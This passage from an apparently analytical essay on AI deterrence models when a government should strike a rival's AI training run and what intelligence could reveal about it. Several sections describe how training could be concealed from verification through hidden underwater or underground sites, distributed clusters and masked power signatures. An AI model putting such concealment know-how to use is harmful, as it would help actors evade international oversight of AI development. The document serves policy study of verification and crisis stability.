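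METR published that judgment on November 5, 16 weeks after the date in question, and it had access to internal data that no foreign government could count on. Even with that access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. An uncertainty of 16 weeks is tolerable at today's pace, but during a recursion ten times as fast as ordinary research, 16 weeks would bring about three years of ordinary progress.

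### Whether a red line can come early enough

MIRI's objection to MAIM rests on this difficulty. *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that deterrence needs a red line that a rival must cross to reach the dangerous result, and that the other side must be able to see the crossing and act on it. Hendrycks had proposed thousands of AIs doing fully automated research as an example of such a line. MIRI replied that this is the latest point at which anyone could react. A company may already have AIs writing software on their own, which nobody objects to, and the step from there to a decisive advantage could be very short. It would also not be a single visible step, because AI's help to researchers grows smoothly, which lets a rival advance by the small steps that Delaney described.

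Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that would make automated research possible, is also difficult. Abilities arrive together, so a model built to be good at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be even in a narrow field such as finding software flaws. MIRI also sees the MAIM proposal as circular, because a state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections it can't tell when to carry out the threat.

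*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. The paper also argues that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. A state could also use early, limited sabotage to show a rival that it had gone too far. If recursion turns out to be too late a line, Hendrycks and Khoja expect inspections to support earlier lines with wider margins.

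Their argument about ambiguity is good as far as deterrence goes. A rival that doesn't know where the line is may stay well back from it. But the pressure to strike is felt by the government making the threat, and vagueness does not help that government decide. If it has a definite line in private and stays vague in public, it gets the benefit of both. If its officials have never agreed on a line, they will have to argue about one while the rival's research speeds up. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer on timing also assumes that somebody notices the recursion near its start, and the 16 weeks of doubt about Anthropic's July models make that less likely. (What outsiders could see is a matter for "Judging a hidden project in little time".)

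MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, which outsiders can observe more easily. Barnett favors a ceiling on the compute used in any training run, because he sees no reliable sign that a point of no return is near. Such a ceiling is clear, but it has to be lowered as training methods improve. With the chip speed assumed above, a 10,000-chip cluster would need about 290 days for 10^26 operations. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third within a year, the same cluster could match the result in about 96 days, and at the fastest rate Barnett cites it would take five days. The ceiling also forbids a great deal of harmless work, and governments would have to accept that loss before they had seen the danger.

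### One deadline or several

A single deadline like the one in premise 2 probably exists only for a crash program that depends on one run, keeps its checkpoints at home and aims for something no existing model can do. Otherwise there is a series of smaller deadlines, and an attacker gains less by acting before any one of them. Suppose a government thinks one of a rival's next 12 monthly upgrades will be dangerous, and that each is equally likely to be the one. If it lets the next upgrade pass, it accepts a one-in-twelve chance of being too late, whereas it would certainly be too late if it knew the danger lay in a single run and let that run finish.

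Smaller deadlines are easier to resist, but there are more of them. If the government has a 5 percent chance of giving in each month, it has about a 46 percent chance of attacking within a year. The monthly chance might also change, because the same officials would be returning to the same plans. It might rise with every alarm or fall as alarms pass without disaster. With a single deadline, the case for that strike is gone once the run is over and the model has been copied, but after an ordinary upgrade the government can always argue that it should stop the next one.

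## Strike now or wait: how a deadline changes the choice

A government that fears a rival's unfinished model can strike now or spend more time finding out whether it needs to. Premise 4 is that a deadline forces it to decide quickly and on weak evidence. Political scientists have long studied states that see a rival gaining on them. Their work explains why such a state might want to fight, but it is less helpful on when the state should act. A small calculation can make the timing clearer.

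### Why a state might fight before its rival grows stronger

In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, his lecture notes for an MIT course, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera proposes that the risk of war grows with fluctuations in states' relative power. He calls a period before such a shift a window. A declining state with a window may attack, thinking war is better now than later. It may also take bigger risks in diplomacy, because war now looks less bad. The declining state has little reason to settle, since the rival can break any promise once it is stronger, so negotiations are also cut short. Van Evera's examples include the Soviet Union's dealings with Finland in 1939, which ended in war before the Finns had understood how far Moscow would go.

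The rising state, by contrast, wants peace until it has finished rising. It therefore has good reason to behave well in the meantime whatever it intends to do later, so the declining state can learn very little about its intentions from that behavior.

Levy writes in *Preventive War* that a declining state fears losing bargaining leverage, facing growing demands from the other side, and fighting a later war on worse terms. But a war also harms the state that starts it. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why two states that understand this don't agree on a division that reflects their strength and avoid fighting. Part of his answer is that each state has private information about its own strength and resolve, and reasons to mislead the other about both. The rest is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot make others believe that it will keep a promise it will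 later want to break.

A numerical example adapted from *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows how this can lead to war even when neither side is mistaken about anything. Suppose two states divide benefits worth 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the benefits and leave the winner with the other 80 a year. Today each state has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 40 a year to each, and both would rather split the benefits equally and get 50 each.

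Now suppose that from next year one state's chance of winning will be 90 percent. War will then be worth 72 a year to it, so it will demand at least 72 and leave the other state at most 28. The declining state can fight now for an expected 40 a year. If it keeps the peace, the most it can get is all 100 this year and 28 in each later year. Both totals reach 240 after six years, and over any longer period war gives it more. Both states would still prefer a permanent equal split to a war. The rising state would promise one if that were the only way to avoid an attack, but next year it would gain by breaking the promise, and there is no world government to enforce it.

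In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept," not because it expects the other state to attack it later. This fits the AI case, where a government may expect to be powerless after its rival finishes the model without expecting an invasion.

Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when power shifts by more than the amount that peace saves. In the example, the rival's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points before a patient state would fight. A smaller upgrade wouldn't be enough on its own, though a government that looks far ahead may count several together. Powell finds the same mechanism in preemptive war. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps talking gives that advantage to the other side. A government that lets a rival's training run finish is in a similar position, because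 waiting allows power to shift.

The same arithmetic suggests that a shift in power would not justify war between nuclear states. If a war destroyed more than a third of the benefits, no shift would be large enough, because a one-half chance of winning can rise by only 50 percentage points. A nuclear war would destroy far more than a third. But this assumes that war would harm the rising state just as much after it gained power, and people fear that a decisive strategic advantage would reduce that harm. If the rival could then take everything without losses of its own, the declining state would be left with nothing, and a government that looked far enough ahead might prefer even a terrible war today.

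In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon himself doubts that AI will have this effect, partly because nobody could test a disarming strike in the real world before relying on it. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that an unfounded fear of such a strike could still lead to a preventive attack.

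Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the commitment problem to a United States lead in AI and find two reasons for China or another rival to discount its promise of restraint. First, a penalty that would deter the United States today, such as a loss of reputation or money, might look trivial beside what the country could gain from a decisive advantage. Second, the officials who made the promise may leave office, or may want different things once domination becomes possible.

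Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, or whether it would use one to destroy other states. The promise then only has to make a slightly too worried rival slightly less worried. Uncertainty lowers the expected harm from waiting and, in the calculation that follows, also gives the rival a reason to find out more before acting.

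*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that private information and the commitment problem both create a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence, and that the commitment problem matters more. That may be right about the motive for war, but Powell's example assumes that everyone knows how far power will shift and when. A government watching a secret training run knows neither, so its choice depends heavily on what it could learn by waiting.

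### The choice in numbers

Suppose a government watching a rival's training run thinks there is a 60 percent chance (p) that the project is dangerous. On a scale where losing to a dangerous model is a loss of 100 (L), a strike does harm of 30 (C) whether or not the project is dangerous, because it brings retaliation, deaths and the anger of other countries. The strike has a 60 percent chance (s) of stopping a dangerous project. These numbers are invented to show how the four quantities affect each other.

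If the government never strikes, it loses 100 whenever the project is dangerous:

p × L = 0.6 × 100 = 60

If it strikes now, it pays 30 for certain, and it still loses 100 if the project is dangerous and the strike fails:

C + p × (1 − s) × L = 30 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 100 = 54

Striking now is therefore slightly better than never striking. In general, striking is better when p is greater than C/(s × L), which here is 30/60, or one half. If these were the only options, a government would attack if it were 55 percent sure but not if it were 45 percent sure.

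But the government can also wait. Suppose that in a month it will learn for certain whether the project is dangerous. If the project is harmless, the government does not strike and loses nothing. If it is dangerous, the government strikes, losing 30 plus a 40 percent chance of losing another 100, for an expected loss of 70. The government now puts the chance of danger at 60 percent, so its expected loss from waiting is 0.6 × 70 = 42.

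The month's wait carries a risk, h, that the window closes before the government can act. The rival finishes the model and copies it, and the government is left with the cost of never having struck, which is 60. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

(1 − h) × 42 + h × 60 = 42 + 18h

This is less than 54 as long as h is below two thirds. So a government that believes a strike is justified should still wait a month for a reliable answer, even if it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it will lose the opportunity in that time. An immediate strike would have a 40 percent chance of hitting a harmless project.

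Real intelligence is imperfect, so suppose the answer is right 80 percent of the time, whether the project is dangerous or harmless. The government then gets a true alarm 48 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.8) and a false alarm 8 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.2). It strikes after every alarm, which costs 0.56 × 30 for the strikes and 0.48 × 40 for the chance that a strike on a dangerous project fails, 36 in all. It also misses a dangerous project 12 percent of the time, which adds 12. The total cost of waiting is 48, or 48 + 12h with the risk of closure, so waiting is better than striking now only if h is below 50 percent. If the answer is right only 65 percent of the time, the cost is 52.5 + 7.5h and the limit falls to 20 percent.

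| What the government does | Expected cost if the window stays open | Risk of closure above which it should strike now | Chance that a strike hits a harmless project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes now | 54 | | 40% |
| Waits for an answer that is always right | 42 | 67% | 0% |
| Waits for an answer that is right 80% of the time | 48 | 50% | 14% |
| Waits for an answer that is right 65% of the time | 52.5 | 20% | 26% |

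An answer that is right only 60 percent of the time is worthless in this example. Even after a reassuring report the government would still put the chance of danger at one half, which is the point where it is indifferent between striking and holding back. The quality of the information therefore matters as much as the closeness of the deadline. ("Judging a hidden project in little time" considers how good the information is likely to be.)

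A less worried government, one that puts the chance of danger at 40 percent, has an expected loss of 40 if it never strikes and 46 if it strikes now, so it will not attack on its current information. Waiting for a perfect answer has an expected loss of 28 + 12h, which is lower than 40 unless the window is certain to close (h = 1). The deadline therefore gives this government no reason to rush into a strike. But if it waits, it has a 40 percent chance of learning that the project is dangerous, and if it learns that in time, it attacks. Better information makes strikes more accurate, but not always rarer. Powell makes a similar point about the 1930s, when Britain's growing certainty about Hitler's aims made it more willing to fight.

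### Deadlines with and without a date

The limits in the table apply to h, the chance that the window closes during the wait, and h depends on what the government knows about the date. If it knows the date exactly, h is zero for any inquiry that finishes in time, which favors waiting until just before the deadline. Waiting then beats striking now if the inquiry's answer is right more than 60 percent of the time. The government may also have time for several weak inquiries, which together can give a better answer. If three inquiries are each right 65 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority verdict is right 72 percent of the time. Mistakes in intelligence are often not independent, however, because different analysts may rely on the same bad source.

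In the earlier example, the run will end between day 80 and day 120, with every day equally likely. A month-long inquiry that starts on day 50 still carries no risk. If it starts on day 80, it ends on day 110, when there is a 75 percent chance that the run is over. That is above the two-thirds limit, so the government should strike on day 80 even though a month's wait would bring a perfect answer. It would have done better to start the inquiry earlier and finish by day 80. In effect, the earliest date the run could end becomes the deadline. If the run ends on day 112, the government has lost 32 days of investigation and diplomacy because it did not know the date.

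The risk also grows while the run continues. A ten-day inquiry that begins on day 80 has a one-in-four chance of being too late. If the run is still going on day 90, the chance for the next ten days is one in three, and on day 100 it is one in two. A government that could get an 80 percent answer would accept the risk on days 80 and 90 and be undecided on day 100. A government that could get a 65 percent answer would attack on day 80.

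With the 12 monthly upgrades from the previous section, h starts at about 8 percent, well below even the 20 percent limit, so the government has reason to keep waiting. But h will rise with each release that passes without trouble if the government still believes that one of the 12 must be dangerous.

Preparation time forces an earlier decision even when the run's end date is known. If a strike takes three weeks to prepare and the run ends on day 112, the government has to give the order by about day 90. If the run might end as early as day 80, it has to give the order before day 60, while the rival is still at an early stage and the evidence is presumably weaker. It can put off part of the decision by starting preparations without committing to a strike, then cancelling if the news is good. But the rival may notice the preparations and respond. "Why exposed sites restrain less near the end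 of a dash" considers this risk.

The risk that a target will move has the same effect as an uncertain date. Even if the government knows exactly when the run ends, it may worry that the developer will first send a checkpoint abroad or shift the work to an undiscovered site. Suppose it puts the risk of such a move within the month at 15 percent, and the risk that the run ends early at 10 percent. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.85 × 0.90, or 23.5 percent. Together the two risks would make the government strike without a 65 percent answer, though neither would alone.

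These cases support Mazarr's worry that the moment of danger will be so hard to identify that MAIM produces a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." They also show why a faster race might be safer or more dangerous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states misjudge each other. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. In the calculation, speed alone raises h and favors an early strike, while transparency improves the answer and favors waiting. Kreps's case therefore depends on the race being transparent as well as fast, which a secret crash program would not be.

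The government may also be wrong about h. Van Evera thinks windows are "common in perception, rare in reality," and in *Causes of War* he blames such misperceptions for many modern wars. Suppose the true risk of closure is 10 percent, but a government expecting an answer that is 80 percent accurate believes the risk is 60 percent and strikes now. It accepts a 40 percent chance of bombing a harmless project, when waiting would have cut that to 14 percent. Its expected loss is 54 instead of 49.2. The difference looks small on this scale, but each strike that waiting would have avoided might have started a war.

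### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that a successful strike ends the danger, but a strike usually only delays the rival. If the rival rebuilds and trains the model later, the attacker has avoided only part of the loss. Suppose the delay is worth half of L to the attacker, perhaps because it gains time to catch up. A successful strike then saves 50 instead of 100, and with a 60 percent chance of success the expected saving against a dangerous project is 30. That equals the cost of the strike, so the government would have no net expected gain from attacking even if it were certain of the danger. At the original belief of 60 percent, the delay would have to be worth more than five sixths of L to justify a strike. The earlier calculation gave delays of a few weeks for a developer with off-site checkpoints, and these are unlikely to be worth that much unless the attacker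 is about to finish its own model.

The figure of 30 for a strike may also be far too low, because it includes no serious allowance for nuclear war. Suppose nuclear war would be ten times as bad as losing to the model, or 1,000 on this scale. Each percentage point of risk then adds 10 to the figure for a strike. If the government is 60 percent sure that the project is dangerous, adding 6 is enough to make never striking the better choice, which corresponds to a 0.6 percent risk of nuclear war. If it were certain, it could accept a risk of up to 3 percent. These low limits may help explain why Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless.

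The conclusion changes if leaders think losing would be as bad as a nuclear war. Each percentage point of added risk then adds only 1 to the expected loss, and a government that is 60 percent sure could accept an added risk of up to 6 percent. Patell and Guest warn that a state might judge the risk of nuclear escalation worth taking to escape a threat to its existence. So the choice depends heavily on how bad leaders think defeat would be compared with nuclear war, which intelligence gathering cannot settle.

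Waiting also gives negotiators the month to work, a benefit the calculation omits. If talks had a one-in-five chance of stopping a dangerous project before the window closed, the expected loss from waiting for a perfect answer would fall from 42 to 33.6, as long as the window stayed open. The government could then accept a 77 percent risk of the window closing, up from 67 percent. The deadline might also help the talks by making the threat more credible.

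The calculation also gives the rival nothing to do. A real rival can hide, speed up, threaten retaliation or attack first, and its choices depend on what it expects the government to do. That makes p, s, C and h the results of the contest, though the calculation treats them as fixed. ("Why exposed sites restrain less near the end of a dash" deals with these reactions.)

### Published models of the race

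Most published models include both sides' choices but are about whether a state should race, not whether it should strike. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one of them builds AGI and gets the larger benefit. If that advantage outweighs the perceived risk of acceleration, both tend to accelerate, even though both might prefer to slow down together. If the risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to go slowly becomes more stable. Neither country can attack the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly gives two states a choice between racing toward superintelligence and pausing. It allows for a "safe loss," in which the rival wins but the loser remains safe. A state that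 expected that outcome would have much less reason to strike.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a game played once between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Root then adds AI-enabled "wonder weapons," repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each addition makes the contest less stable. Cooperation becomes possible again when he includes accumulating risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. His result is a reason for caution about the strike-or-wait calculation, in which only one side can attack.

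Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes closest to the question of timing. In his model two players decide when to deploy AGI, and "preemption" means deploying first, with no attack on anyone. Waiting normally has value when an investment is risky and irreversible, because a player can learn more before committing. Tan finds that this value collapses if the first to deploy takes nearly everything and a disaster would hit both players equally. The size of the disaster then cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. He calls the result a "suicide region," a range of conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The region widens as the possible disaster gets worse.

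The option to strike removes this cancellation. A player that can stop its rival from deploying can reduce the chance of the shared disaster, so the size of the disaster matters to its choice again and becomes part of L in the strike-or-wait calculation. If a government fears that the rival's model will escape control and raises L from 100 to 150, the belief needed to justify a strike falls from 50 percent to 33 percent. A danger to both countries, which Root found could support cooperation, would then also make an attack easier to justify.

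## Judging a hidden project in little time

Premise 3 is that the would-be striker cannot tell exactly when its rival's training run will be complete, and premise 4 is that it must therefore decide quickly and on weak evidence. In the strike-or-wait calculation, waiting is worthwhile only if it brings good information, so both premises depend on what a foreign intelligence service could learn about the project and how soon.

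### What outsiders can observe

Epoch AI keeps a public catalog of large data centers, and its *Methodology* lists three features to look for in satellite images: cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Sites open in stages over months or years, so a series of images also shows when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Infrared images can show whether a site is in use, because chips that run constantly keep the site's temperature within a narrow range all day (Scher and Thiergart, 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*).

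A site's compute is hard to estimate from outside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a catalog entry updated in September 2026, puts a site in Nebraska at 237 megawatts and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit). Epoch expects 395 megawatts and 904,000 equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Compute would multiply by about 4.5 while power rose by two thirds, because newer chips do more work per watt. An observer who knew the site's power draw but not its chips could therefore be wrong about its compute several times over. Even the power figure is uncertain, since TechSpot reports that Epoch's estimates can be off by a factor of two depending on how fast the cooling fans turn. The entry lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative, even though Google is not trying to mislead anyone about Omaha.

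Chip purchases are another clue. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips with no known owner. But they would also need to know where the chips are, and Epoch's catalog covers sites that hold only 15 percent of the total.

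Changes in what researchers do can also give a project away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A halt in publishing would be a weaker sign today, because AI companies already publish little about their best models. A government might still notice if several leading researchers left their jobs and moved to the same remote town.

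None of this reveals what a run is for, how far along it is, whether it uses a new algorithm or where the developer keeps copies. Scher and Thiergart think satellites probably can't even distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. An AI data center may have nothing to do with a leading model. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute.

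Satellites can't detect the end of a training run, because the chips usually go straight on to another job. The developer doesn't have to announce it either. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a chart Anthropic published in December that included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best public one. The public learned of all three only because Anthropic chose to publish the chart.

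A sensor at the site could do better than a satellite. In a training run the chips alternate, about once a second, between computing and exchanging results, so the site's power draw pulses. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a data center's power supply. The meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms on 1 percent of inference workloads. Operators who tried to hide the pulse could often do so for a few minutes, but over a whole day the meter detected most of them, and hiding the pulse used extra compute. These results come from simulated power data, and other equipment with a regular cycle also sets off the meter. A foreign intelligence service would have to plant the meter secretly unless the two governments had agreed on inspections. Even then, the service would learn only that a training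 run was under way, not what was being trained.

### Compute as a guide to danger

Analysts rely on buildings and chips because they can count them. Jason Ross Arnold questioned this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a critique of MAIM, arguing that new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter as much as compute, chips and data centers. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending far less than American developers did on comparable models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. But DeepSeek had published a paper a month earlier on V3, the model it turned into R1, so American officials had much of the evidence and missed its implications.

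Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 support Arnold's argument. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released that year were trained with under 10^26 operations, and some of those advanced the state of the art. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated the company's training compute and that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some capable models. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25.

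At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would finish 10^25 operations in 29 days. That many H100s draw about 10 megawatts, roughly the level below which satellites stop reliably detecting data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. A site a tenth as large would use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But training a model that matters may no longer require a site large enough to be detected reliably.

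Photographs also can't show improvements in training methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public designs and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, so the proportions may differ for leading models. Even a spy inside the company could miss progress from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, so a spy who stole only the pre-training results would have seen almost no progress.

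Compute is still useful evidence. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because developers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. After allowing for that, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80 percent. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so another developer might need a bigger site to get the same result. A country's stock of chips is therefore a fair guide to how much AI research it can do in a year, but a government choosing a target and a date also has to know which run is dangerous, and the stock of chips is a poor guide to that.

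### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an intelligence service watches for warning signs of a dangerous training run, such as a new cluster, unusual secrecy and a sudden transfer of staff. Suppose also that 5 percent of large runs are dangerous, and that the signs appear in 90 percent of dangerous runs and 10 percent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 large runs, the signs would appear in 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 45 of the 140 runs with warning signs, or about 32 percent, would be dangerous.

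An official in a hurry may hear "90 percent" and take the alarm as near proof. In the strike-or-wait example, striking was better than never striking only if the chance of danger was above 50 percent, so this alarm would not be enough. Still, it would raise that chance more than sixfold, which leaders would find hard to ignore. A second sign of the same quality would raise the chance to 81 percent if it were independent of the first. It would add little if both came from the same informant, or if the second agency had read the first agency's report.

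| Share of large runs that are dangerous | Signs appear in dangerous runs | Signs appear in harmless runs | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% | 21% |
| 5% | 90% | 2% | 70% |

Nobody can measure the figures in the first two columns, because no run has yet given anyone a decisive advantage. A service can estimate the third by checking how often the signs it relies on would have appeared in past runs. This third figure matters a great deal. If the signs appeared in 2 percent of harmless runs instead of 10 percent, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 32 to 70 percent.

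The first column depends on people's views about AI. Someone who shares Mazarr's expectation of a thousand incremental steps might put the share of dangerous runs at 1 percent or lower, and would treat almost every alarm as false. Someone who expects a sudden breakthrough might say 20 percent and want to act on the first alarm. The two could study the same photographs, reason correctly, and still give their leaders opposite advice.

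The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of runs watched. A service that watched 20 harmless runs in a year would have an 88 percent chance of at least one false alarm, and it would have to decide at each alarm whether the threat was real.

### Concealment and bluff

The rival may know which signs the service looks for. If it disguised its dangerous runs so that only 30 percent of them showed those signs, a run that set off an alarm would have a 14 percent chance of being dangerous. A run that set off no alarm would have a 3.9 percent chance, up from 0.6 percent without the disguise and only slightly below the service's initial estimate of 5 percent.

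A determined state could also hide the site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a run on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea is technically feasible, though the hands-on maintenance that large runs need would be extremely difficult there. Satellites would probably detect the construction, but finding a completed site would be much harder. Underground sites would be easier to maintain and to build unnoticed. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that intelligence methods would also struggle with training spread over many small clusters.

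Hendrycks and Khoja are less worried because they think leading data centers are too big and too hot to put underground easily. That is probably true of the largest commercial sites, but it is less reassuring if a dangerous model needs only a tenth of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest of these would be difficult to conceal.

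Deception can make a project look weaker or stronger than it is. Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to spread false information that understates its progress. A project might also overstate its progress, since companies exaggerate to attract investors and governments do so to impress rivals. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and many Americans believed in a "missile gap" until satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles. A boast about an algorithm would be harder to check because, unlike a missile launcher, an algorithm can't be photographed.

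Arnold describes how overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could lead to disaster. In one case, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud service. Washington sabotages the project and China retaliates. In the other, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture and China gets superintelligence first. He thinks China can judge its rival's progress more easily, because security at American AI companies is lax and Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate. Chinese developers do publish the weights of many of their models, which gives Americans a good view of finished models but not of those still in training.

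Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence and is not a fault of MAIM. They want rivals to discuss their red lines and accept transparency measures, so that each has less to guess about the other. They seem right that the problem is not specific to MAIM, since a government that had never heard of it could misread a data center just as badly. But a government that has adopted MAIM will also have attack plans ready, so a misreading is more likely to end in an attack.

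They also argue that if a rival rejected transparency and hardened its sites despite milder measures against it, this would give "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. This is too strong, because harmless projects also have good reasons for secrecy. If 5 percent of projects were dangerous, and 95 percent of dangerous projects and 80 percent of harmless ones refused to open up, a refusal would raise the chance that a project was dangerous only to about 6 percent. For example, METR reports that Anthropic invited it to do an assessment but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

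### From the first sign to a strike

A strike requires four steps: somebody notices the project, analysts work out what it is, leaders decide, and the armed forces or hackers carry out the order. In the earlier example, a strike took three weeks to prepare and leaders had to order it before day 60. If the run is first noticed on day 40, analysts and leaders have 19 days in total to assess it and decide. If the run takes only 29 days, as 10^26 operations would on 100,000 chips, they have eight days even if somebody notices it on day 1.

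| Step | Ways to shorten it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First indication | Watch more sites with automated sensors | More false alarms |
| Analysis | Skip checks, assume the worst about unknowns | Harmless projects look dangerous |
| Decision | Plan in advance, delegate authority | Leaders act on old assumptions, or don't decide at all |
| Execution | Put forces or malware in place beforehand | The rival may discover them |

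Automation helps most with the first step. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, argues that the advantage in a future conflict will go to the side that "cues decisions at machine speed." Asia Times reports that the company MizarVision used AI to find military equipment in commercial satellite images, which cut the time from satellite pass to finished intelligence from days to hours. It spotted F-22 fighters at the Ovda air base before an operation began. Faster image analysis would save a day or two of the 19, but it would leave open the main question of what a training run is for, which has no known shape to look for as an F-22 does.

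Analysts could save more time by skipping checks. If a second, independent source takes three weeks to confirm an alarm, a government with 19 days will have to decide without it. It will then act on a 32 percent chance of danger, when confirmation would have raised that to 81 percent. Analysts could also assume the worst about anything they can't explain. If every dangerous run then sets off the alarm, but so do 40 percent of harmless ones, an alarm means only a 12 percent chance of danger. Leaders who don't know about this assumption may think the warning is much stronger than it is.

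Leaders must also decide how certain they need to be, and they can't settle that with intelligence. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the test-ban talks of 1963, when seismologists could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could accept, rather than seismologists' estimates. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. A government judging a rival's training run would face the same kind of argument and have less time for it.

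RAND's *Two Moonshots* exercise shows how such an argument might go. In each of six runs, players discussed the crisis under a simulated National Security Advisor and recommended a response to the president. They first heard from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asked for government help, saying it had crossed a performance threshold it considered AGI.

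Both reports depended on technical claims, so the players had to judge whether 12 months was realistic for the Chinese program and whether the American company, which wanted something from the government, was right about its own system. The players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a durable first-mover advantage. They also disagreed about how much time was left, and their estimates depended partly on how they defined AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Some of the hurry therefore came from beliefs that the players brought with them, which satellite intelligence would not have changed. The players' task was also probably easier than a real government's would be, because the scenario gave them a date and a budget for the secret program.

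Planning ahead would shorten the decision. In RAND's *Robot Insurgency* exercise, from the same series, participants wanted rapid AI analysis and a detailed response plan before any crisis. Agreeing beforehand on what evidence to look for, as Stokes proposes, has little downside because all the same work is done, only earlier. A ready-made attack plan is riskier. Planners have to guess what the dangerous project will look like, and officials may try to fit the evidence to the plan because it is the only option they can carry out in time.

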